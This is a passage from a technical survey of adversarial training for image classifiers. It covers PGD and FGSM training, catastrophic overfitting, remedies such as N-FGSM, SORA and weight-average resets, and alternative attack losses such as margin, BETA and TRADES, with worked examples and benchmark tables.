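If only one perturbation reaches the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, so the trainer can treat δ as a constant.

In their appendix, Mądry and colleagues claim as a corollary of the theorem that a step against the loss gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, as long as that gradient is not zero. They acknowledge that two of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though they expect training never to hit these exactly. PGD may also return a local peak instead of the maximum. In that case, they argue, the theorem still applies to an attacker confined to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. This is true, but lowering the loss in the smaller region does not guarantee a lower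 loss in the rest of the ball, where the two-ReLU network had its error. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, and relies on good results in practice.

The corollary fails for a different reason, even with an exact attack. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that an update using the gradient at an optimal perturbation can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a simple counterexample in a lecture. It has one weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ, so the highest loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation is a maximiser, and the gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1. According to the corollary, lowering θ should therefore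 reduce the highest loss, but |θ| rises whichever way θ moves.

The proof contains a small mistake. Mądry and colleagues show that φ rises along the gradient h and conclude that it falls along −h. That inference is valid for an ordinary smooth function but not for a maximum of several functions, because the worst perturbation along h can differ from the worst one along −h.

In the counterexample, θ = 0 is already the best value, so no direction could have lowered the loss. With two weights, the update can raise the highest loss even when another direction would lower it. Suppose that two perturbations tie for the highest loss and that their weight gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The table gives the changes in loss for a learning rate of 0.1, treating both losses as linear in the weights.

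| Update | First perturbation | Second perturbation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step against the first gradient | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Step against the second gradient | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Step against (0, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The vector (0, 1) is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Stepping against it lowers both losses equally and decreases the worst-case loss as steeply as possible. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), searches for this direction. There can be infinitely many maximisers, but DDi approximates the steepest direction from a finite number of them, according to the appendix to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

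How often this happens in real training is less clear. Cevher's lecture shows that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, but the counterexample needs exactly equal losses. If the first perturbation in the table had a loss 0.01 higher than the second, a step against its gradient would lower the worst case for any learning rate below 0.01. A near-tie is therefore harmful only when the learning rate is too large relative to the gap between the losses.

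A bad step need not ruin the training either. After the step against the first gradient, the second perturbation has the highest loss, so an exact attack returns it next. Stepping against its gradient brings the total changes in the two losses to −0.4 and −0.1, so the worst-case loss is now 0.1 lower than at the start. More generally, if the loss is convex in the weights, Danskin's theorem makes the gradient at any maximiser a valid subgradient, as the appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out. Subgradient methods converge with suitably shrinking steps, although single steps can raise the loss. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so this is only a possible explanation of why standard training works.

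On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and initially gained robustness faster in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that standardises activations across a batch). But PGD training did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are the usual choice. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

Solving both the attacker's and the trainer's problems exactly doesn't guarantee convergence either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which the attacker and the trainer take turns giving the best response to the other's last move. The paper proves that this process may never settle, even for a linear classifier on a simple data distribution, although the game has a single equilibrium, at which the classifier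 is robust. The proof does not describe the standard training loop exactly, because a real trainer takes small steps instead of solving its side completely, but the paper also reports non-convergence in experiments.

### Measuring how far the attack has converged

The loss on the attacked images doesn't show whether a search is finished, because a low value can mean either a robust network or a weak attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed a separate measure in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019). Their first-order stationary condition is the largest further increase in loss that the current gradient g promises anywhere in the ball. For the ℓ∞ norm it has a simple form:

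$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

The value is never negative, and a smaller value means better convergence. It is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every entry of δ with a non-zero gradient is already at its limit in the gradient's direction.

In the earlier linear example with weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.3, PGD started at δ = (0.1, −0.2). The score there is 1.9, so $1-p_y$ is 0.130 and the gradient is 0.130 × (−2, 1). This gives c = 0.130 × (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.169. When the attack reaches (−0.3, 0.3), c is zero and the search is complete.

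Wang and colleagues used the measure to vary the quality of the attack during training. They found that well-converged perturbations were essential for robustness in the later stages, but were unnecessary in the early stages and could even make the final network less robust. They therefore set a limit on c that starts loose and tightens over time. The attack on each image stops once it has converged far enough to meet the limit, so it takes more steps later in training.

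The measure fails in the same cases as the gradient it uses. It is zero at a low peak as well as at the highest one. It also contains the factor $1-p_y$, so saturation makes it small whether or not the attack has moved. If the logits in the linear example were ten times larger, c at the starting point would be about 0.00000007 instead of 0.169, which is small enough to count as converged under any practical limit.

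## Single-step attacks and the sudden loss of robustness

FGSM training takes two forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with eleven for PGD-10 training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 33 minutes for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 116 minutes for PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FGSM training took 2.3 hours and PGD training took 7.9 hours.

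A network trained with FGSM can lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch (one pass through the training images), while still classifying FGSM examples correctly. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is much more abrupt than robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robustness that occurs late in multi-step training.

### When one step is enough

FGSM finds the highest loss in the ε-ball whenever each entry of the input gradient keeps the same sign throughout the ball. From any perturbation in the ball, we can move one colour value at a time to its limit in the direction of its gradient's sign. The loss never falls along the way, and we end at the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. The gradient signs stay the same if the loss is linear or curves only slightly.

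A single-step attack can fail when the loss curves more. Suppose the input has one value, ε = 1, and changing the value by δ raises the loss by 2δ − 2δ².

| δ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in loss | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Slope | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1 and gains nothing. PGD takes five steps of 0.1 to reach δ = 0.5, where the gain of 0.5 is the highest in the ball.

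More generally, suppose a step of size δ raises the loss by gδ − cδ²/2, where g > 0 is the initial slope and c is the curvature. The gain peaks at δ = g/c, so FGSM, which always takes the full step ε, finds the worst-case perturbation as long as c is at most g/ε. If c exceeds 2g/ε, FGSM lowers the loss, and researchers call the result an abnormal adversarial example.

Training can make the problem worse because it lowers the loss only at the point the attack returns. If an update raises the curvature in the example from 4 to 6, the loss at δ = 1 falls by 1, but the highest loss in the ball falls by only 0.17. An update can therefore lower the training loss mostly by increasing the curvature, with little gain in robustness.

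### The collapse in a training log

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM and its clean accuracy rose. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

Larger perturbations make a collapse more likely. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture at ε = 16/255, starting FGSM from a random point. The table compares the checkpoint that had the highest PGD-10 accuracy with the network at the end of training.

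| Accuracy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| FGSM | 34.3% | 76.6% |
| PGD-10 | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 12.6% | 0.0% |

If the trainer logs only clean and FGSM accuracy, this failure looks like rapid progress. Pan counts a run as collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for three more, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. A gap between FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy is not a reliable warning, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

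After a collapse, the loss along the FGSM direction resembles the one-dimensional example. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network with steps of different sizes. It classified 91% of images correctly after an FGSM step of 5/255, but only 38% after a step of 3/255. So for many images, the longer step passed over an adversarial example and ended at a point the network classified correctly. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, because the network fits perturbations of certain sizes instead of the whole ball.

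### Four early remedies

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed many ways to keep single-step training stable. Four of them illustrate the main ideas. The settings given here come from Teymourian and colleagues' comparison.

Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced the random start in 2020. Their method adds the same random noise that PGD starts with, then takes a single sign step of 1.25ε and clips the result to the ε-ball. If the sign does not depend on the noise, each input value changes by 0.86ε on average, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the method's success to these smaller perturbations. The method still fails at ε = 16/255, where robustness collapses.

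Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed gradient alignment (GradAlign) in the same year. It computes the input gradient at the clean image and at a random point in the ball, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two. It adds 0.2 × (1 − cosine) to the training loss, which penalises gradients that change direction. Minimising this term means differentiating an expression that already contains gradients, which makes training almost three times as slow as plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD training, so it lost the speed advantage that is the reason for using a single-step attack.

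In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM, which draws larger noise, between −2ε and 2ε, takes a sign step of ε, and clips only to the valid pixel range. A pixel value can end up 3ε from where it started, and the average change is 1.25ε under the same assumption as before. Smaller perturbations therefore can't explain why N-FGSM works. Teymourian and colleagues argue that variety in perturbation size is what matters, because it stops the network from fitting one size.

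Local-linearity penalties measure how far the loss departs from a straight line. ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, picks two random points in the ball and a third on the line between them. It penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value that linear interpolation gives there. In the one-dimensional example, with points at 0, 1 and 0.5, interpolation gives a gain of 0 and the true gain is 0.5, so the squared difference is 0.25. ELLE needs three extra forward passes but does not differentiate a gradient.

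### The FastAT benchmark

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the networks, training schedules and data differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. They trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, with no extra data. Every run used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1. For the final test, they used the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

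The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for selected methods, with the CIFAR-10 training time in the last column. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information stored during earlier epochs. NuAT penalises differences between clean and attacked logits across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
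|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 49 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

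These scores understate how often training collapses, because the chosen checkpoint can come from before the collapse. Even so, scores varied between CIFAR-10 runs by 5 points for the random start and by 25 for ELLE. With only three runs and a mean of 32.5%, ELLE's wide spread suggests that one of its runs scored close to zero.

Pan and Yao conclude from their benchmark that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result is used. They say they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it. PGD with averaged weights is slightly ahead of every single-step method on both CIFAR datasets, while LIET is ahead of it by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs, so the more important result is that LIET gets this close in 37% of the training time. Pan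 is also an author of LIET.

The ranking also depends on which attack is used for testing. Under PGD-50, LIET scores 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and PGD with averaged weights scores 54.2%, but their order is reversed under AutoAttack.

### Adapting the step size to the curvature

A fixed step fails when the loss becomes more curved during training. Teymourian and colleagues therefore estimate how far away the peak is. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α in the direction p. If the loss is quadratic and curves downwards in that direction, the best step size is

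$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

In the one-dimensional example, a step of 1 changes the slope from 2 to −2. The ratio in the denominator is −1, so the formula gives 1/2, exactly where the peak is.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the trainer already backpropagates the loss on the attacked image to update the weights and only has to continue through one more layer to the input. The method, SORA (second-order adaptive), keeps a running average of the ratio and applies it to the next batch. In practice, SORA fixes the numerator at 0.02 and limits α* to 2ε. It then draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each colour value. At ε = 8/255, α* is below its limit only when the ratio is below 0.68.

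On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout training, and its PGD-10 accuracy was 48.6%, against 48.7% for N-FGSM. The gap was much larger on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 1.9%. On ImageNet-100, the scores were 18.6% for SORA and 15.5% for N-FGSM. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST dropped from 45.6% to 17.2%, so the adaptation accounts for most of the gain there.

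Teymourian and colleagues emphasise that SORA uses the same settings on every dataset, but they calibrated two of the three settings on PathMNIST, where it has its largest advantage. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 on that dataset lowered PGD-10 accuracy to 19.9%. However, GradAlign did poorly there even after tuning, with the best of five settings reaching only 8.7%.

### Replacing the training loss with an upper bound

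You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the single-step attack and change the loss that the trainer minimises. The matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits has a norm of at most ½. If the attack changes the logits by Δz, the loss at the attacked image therefore satisfies

$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\Delta z\cdot(p-y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta z\|_2^2$$

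Here p contains the class probabilities for the clean image, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the cat photograph that the linear classifier mistook for a dog, the three terms are 0.376, 0.282 and 0.121. They add up to 0.78, just above the true loss of 0.76.

Minimising the bound makes the logits respond less to the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.3% to 49.9% for PGD training. N-FGSM's training time rose from 35 to 42 minutes.

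With the random start, however, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee suggest that this attack often returns misleading perturbations, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places. The bound also doesn't cover worse perturbations that the attack misses.

### Following the weights through a collapse

Most remedies change the attack or the loss, but Pan examined the weights. During plain FGSM training, Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. After each batch, the new average is 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights, so it mainly reflects the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. The table covers the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred.

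| | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Running average, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches. A cosine of zero means that the training attack's perturbation was at right angles to the more effective PGD perturbation. The larger fall in PGD-10 accuracy, from 45% to 0.5%, took place over a whole epoch of about 380 batches.

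More frequent measurements revealed a short warning period in which the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Images with small logit margins became vulnerable first. Images that failed at least 100 batches before the typical image had a median margin of 1.02 when measurements began, compared with 1.62 for the rest.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the attack along the way. After the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell along this line by a relative 69% to 77%. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that during the collapse the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so gradient descent does almost nothing to correct the drift.

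The loss is less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests, because label smoothing would give even a perfect classifier a loss of about 1.44. A classifier that guesses evenly among the ten classes would have a loss of 2.30. For a loss between these values, a 7.5% change covers 13% to 20% of the range.

The measurements also depend on recalibrating the batch normalisation layers, which store statistics about their inputs. The stored values do not suit the averaged weights, so Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each test. Without this correction, the averaged network performs at chance level and the effect disappears.

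### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the trainer replaces the current weights with their running average. The threshold was set at 8 points because accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in healthy runs, while collapses began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. The underlying single-step method also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, both for each image and across the batch. Training took about an hour, compared with two for PGD.

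| AutoAttack accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

The reset had little to do with most of these scores. It never occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those scores came from the underlying method, and it occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5%. But with the reset enabled, one of those two seeds trained normally even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that small changes to the measurements can alter which runs collapse, which may explain this.

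The best evidence for the reset comes from controlled tests on the seed where it was needed. With a threshold of 8 points, the run finished at 50.6%. Raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any measurement, gave 50.0%.

The reset barely helps plain FGSM, even though Pan measured the drift on that method. With the reset, plain FGSM reached 38.3%, compared with the benchmark's 37.3%. Pan attributes this to the drift in plain FGSM having a constant direction, which eventually shifts the average too. That fits the result, but it also means that random drift can't fully explain the collapse Pan tracked.

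The paper is a single-author preprint, and its baselines come from the benchmark that Pan co-wrote. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan acknowledges that with so few runs, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%.

### A shortcut through the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting works similarly to a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by altering its training data, so that a small trigger pattern in the input determines the label the model predicts. FGSM uses the true label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. A network could then lower its training loss by recognising patterns in the perturbation instead of the object in the picture.

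To test this, they kept a running average of the FGSM sign pattern for each class and added a term that favours perturbations far from that average. At ε = 16/255, random-start training then ended with a PGD-10 accuracy of 34.0% instead of zero. Collapsed networks also had weights that were unusually large relative to their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave a PGD-10 accuracy of 36.2%. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent the collapse.

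Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch, a standard way to remove backdoors, allowed adversarial training to resume. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return, although seven of the ten combinations of method and fine-tuning they tested remained stable in all three runs.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements fits poorly with the backdoor account. Before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart, but afterwards their distributions overlapped almost completely. One would expect the opposite if the network relied mainly on a separate trigger for each class. They argue that the class patterns are only a small part of the perturbation and that the trigger is weak.

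### Which explanation fits the observations

The order of events suggests that the immediate cause is a failure of the attack. In Pan's runs, the FGSM direction moved away from the PGD direction before robustness fell. Teymourian and colleagues found that input gradients lost their alignment about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. SORA's results on PathMNIST add causal evidence, since most of its robustness there came from adapting the step size.

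After a collapse, FGSM accuracy can rise above clean accuracy. If the attack merely failed, the two would be about equal, so the perturbation must sometimes help the network, as the shortcut account predicts. But the network's familiarity with altered images could also contribute. In one of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-100 networks, accuracy was 39% on clean images, 47% on FGSM examples and 52% on images with only random noise added.

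Pan's results suggest that any shortcut involves more than a few weights. Pan reset the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, restoring their values from before the collapse. This raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% in the healthy network.

If weight drift causes the collapse, the collapse should not lower the training loss, whereas a useful shortcut should. Pan found no improvement, which favours drift, but compared the collapsed weights with averaged weights. Averaging often lowers the loss by itself, so the collapsed weights could still have a lower loss than the unaveraged weights had a few hundred batches earlier. Comparing the unaveraged weights before and after the collapse would be a better test.

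Returning to averaged weights and fine-tuning on clean images both move the network to a region where the single-step attack works again, so the success of these repairs does not show which explanation is correct. The failure of the attack is the best-supported trigger for the loss of robustness. The network may then learn shortcut features, and a nearly flat training loss may explain why it does not recover without intervention.

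### What to monitor and how often

Anyone training with a single-step attack should measure PGD-10 accuracy on about 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. This takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 98,000 for an epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images, so it adds roughly 10% to the computation. An attack with fewer steps can greatly overstate robustness. After a collapse, Pan measured 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack, although PGD-10 broke the network.

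Pan's threshold of 8 points suits the benchmark's settings, but other networks or datasets may need a different one. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 45%, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so a threshold of two or three points would cause many false alarms.

One check per epoch can detect a collapse but will usually miss the warning period. For an earlier signal, the trainer can compute PertAlign, Teymourian and colleagues' name for the cosine between the gradient that the attack uses and the gradient at the attacked image. Like SORA's estimate of the step size, it takes almost no extra computation. The warning lasted 200 to 300 batches in Pan's runs, which used a related cosine, but only about 50 in the run that Teymourian and colleagues describe, so it is sensible to record the value for every batch and check its average every 25 batches. A sharp fall is a reason to run PGD-10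 immediately and, if robustness has dropped, to return to earlier weights. The trainer should keep checkpoints from several epochs back, since a running average of the weights can deteriorate too.

Neither measure detects every failure. In one of Pan's runs, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59% and the cosine at 0.85, while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 26%. Clean test accuracy was 93% in that run, compared with about 80% in runs that did not fail. An unexpected jump in clean accuracy is therefore a reason to test the model with a stronger attack, on images that were not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint.

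## Choosing another loss for the attack

The multi-step attack can maximise a loss other than cross-entropy. The random start, sign steps and projection stay the same, and only the loss used to compute the input gradient changes. The weight update can still use cross-entropy.

### The logit margin, and one search per wrong class

The margin loss, $\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y$, avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors, but it can steer the search in a poor direction. Its gradient depends only on the true class and the wrong class that currently has the largest logit, which may not be the class whose logit the attacker can raise furthest.

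Suppose an attacker may change a single input value by any δ between −1 and 1. There are three classes, the first of which is the true one, with logits $z_1=1$, $z_2=0.5+0.3\,\delta$ and $z_3=-1.5\,\delta$.

| δ | First (true) | Second | Third | Logit margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Correct |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.2 | Correct |

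At δ = 0 the second class has a higher probability than the third, so an attack on the margin that starts there moves right and stops at δ = 1 without causing an error. A margin attack reaches the error at δ = −1 only from starting points below −0.28, which make up 36% of the ball. A cross-entropy attack reaches it from every starting point below 0.62, or 81% of the ball. It follows a weighted average over the wrong classes, and from those points the average points left because the third class, though less probable, changes five times as fast as the second. The same averaging made the attack fail in the earlier linear example.

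Searching for each wrong class separately solves the problem, because the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\,(z_j-z_y)\;=\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,(z_j-z_y)$$

An attack on the third class alone moves left from any start and finds the error. Gowal and other co-authors built a test attack called MultiTargeted on this idea in 2019. Robey and colleagues use the same objective in BETA, short for "best targeted attack", which works as follows:

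1. For every wrong class j, choose a starting perturbation $\delta_j$ in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of $z_j-z_y$ at $x+\delta_j$ and take a step with a standard optimiser. One option is RMSprop, which divides each gradient entry by a running average of its recent size.
3. Project $\delta_j$ back into the ε-ball and the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each search has taken T steps.
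5. Return the perturbation with the highest value of $z_j-z_y$.

With K classes, BETA takes about K − 1 times as much computation as PGD with the same number of steps. For ten classes, a weight update with ten-step BETA takes 9 × 10 + 1 = 91 forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for PGD-10. For 100 classes, it takes 991. Searching separately for each wrong class also doesn't help when the margin of a single wrong class has several peaks, as in the two-ReLU network.

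As a test attack, BETA gives nearly the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps, from one start, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. AutoAttack gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points lower (3 to 17 images in 10,000) and took about five times as long. Most of BETA's strength probably comes from its targeted objective, because a targeted version of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

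BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) minimises the cross-entropy at the perturbation that BETA returns, so it discards eight of the nine perturbations it computes for each CIFAR-10 image. Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that trains on all nine and gives more weight to those with higher margins. They derive the weights from a smooth function, $\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\mu(z_j-z_y)}$. This function is an upper bound on the largest margin, because the sum is at least as large as its largest term, but they present it as a lower bound. The error doesn't weaken the attack, because each search still tries to maximise its own margin.

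### The divergence from the clean prediction

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes both the attack and the weight update. An input is vulnerable either because the network already misclassifies it or because some perturbation changes a correct answer. TRADES has a term for each case:

$$-\ln p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\sum_k p_k(x)\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

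The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as the perturbed probabilities move away from the clean ones. The constant β sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy. For the cat photograph that the linear classifier mistook for a dog, the divergence is 0.102. With β = 5, the value Robey and colleagues use, the loss is 0.376 + 5 × 0.102 = 0.89.

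The attack on the divergence does not use the label. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack needs a random start. It then moves the prediction away from the clean one in whichever direction the start lies. In the linear cat example, half of all random starts lead to the misclassified image, and the rest lead to the opposite corner of the ball, where the divergence is 0.080 and the probability of the correct class, cat, rises from 69% to 84%.

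### A controlled comparison of training attacks

Gowal and colleagues combined three attack losses with two weight updates, the standard update and the TRADES update. They used the same network, ten attack steps and ε = 8/255 throughout. They tested every network with PGD-40 on the margin loss and with a stronger test, their own sequence of three attacks ending with MultiTargeted. The last column gives the stronger test's results for networks trained with 500,000 additional images.

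| Weight update | Attack loss | Clean | Weaker test | Stronger test | Stronger test, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Standard | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
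| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

With the standard update, training against margin attacks looks best in the weaker test but is two points worse than training against cross-entropy attacks in the stronger one. That gap is far larger than the variation between cross-entropy training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The selection of networks doesn't explain it either, because it should favour margin attacks. Gowal and colleagues report the average of ten runs for cross-entropy, but the better of two runs, judged on held-out images, for the other combinations.

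The choice between cross-entropy and KL is less clear with the TRADES update. Cross-entropy is ahead by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 alone, while KL is ahead by 0.47 points with the additional images.

### Why a stronger test attack can train a weaker network

If both searches were exact, the margin attack would give the trainer at least as good a guarantee as cross-entropy. Whenever the ball contains an adversarial example, an exact margin attack returns one, and the cross-entropy there is at least ln 2. Writing $\delta_m$ for its perturbation and $\delta_{CE}$ for the one with the highest cross-entropy, we get

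$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{worst-case error}\right]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\delta_m)}{\ln 2}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\delta_{CE})}{\ln 2}$$

The margin therefore gives the tighter bound. Its poor result in training must come from the inexact search or from how the network generalises to new images.

A tester can run many searches against a fixed network and keep the most damaging result. During training, however, the network changes in response to the attack, and an update can lower the training loss by exploiting a consistent weakness in a short search. In the three-class example, a margin attack from δ = 0 returns δ = 1, where the cross-entropy is 0.64. Training lowers the loss there, mainly by reducing the second class's score. The loss is higher, at 1.13, at the misclassified point δ = −1, but the attack doesn't find that point. If the second class stays ahead of the third at δ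 = 0, the attack keeps moving towards δ = 1, and the error at δ = −1 can remain.

Gowal and colleagues interpret their results as gradient masking. The networks trained with the standard update and margin attacks scored 5.9 points lower on the stronger test than on the weaker one, compared with 3.1 points lower for cross-entropy. The weaker test also used the same loss as the attack used to train the margin networks, so a high score on it is poor evidence of robustness. But Gowal and colleagues didn't examine the individual searches, so a decoy class is only one possible cause.

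Networks trained using KL attacks with the standard update seem to fail differently. They lost only 2.1 points between the two tests, which suggests little masking, but they had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. Training on perturbations that are too weak would produce this pattern, and a KL attack could generate such perturbations because it doesn't use the label and so sometimes raises the probability of the correct class.

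### When the attack has only one step

The first gradient matters more in a single-step attack, because no later step can correct it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) uses the margin loss for this reason. Its method, SEAT, starts at a random point and takes one sign step on the sum of the margin loss and a curvature penalty. The penalty is the absolute difference between the loss at the perturbed image and its linear approximation. Training then minimises the cross-entropy plus the same penalty. The full version also applies "flooding", which replaces a loss L with |L − b| + b, so that training raises the loss whenever it falls below b.

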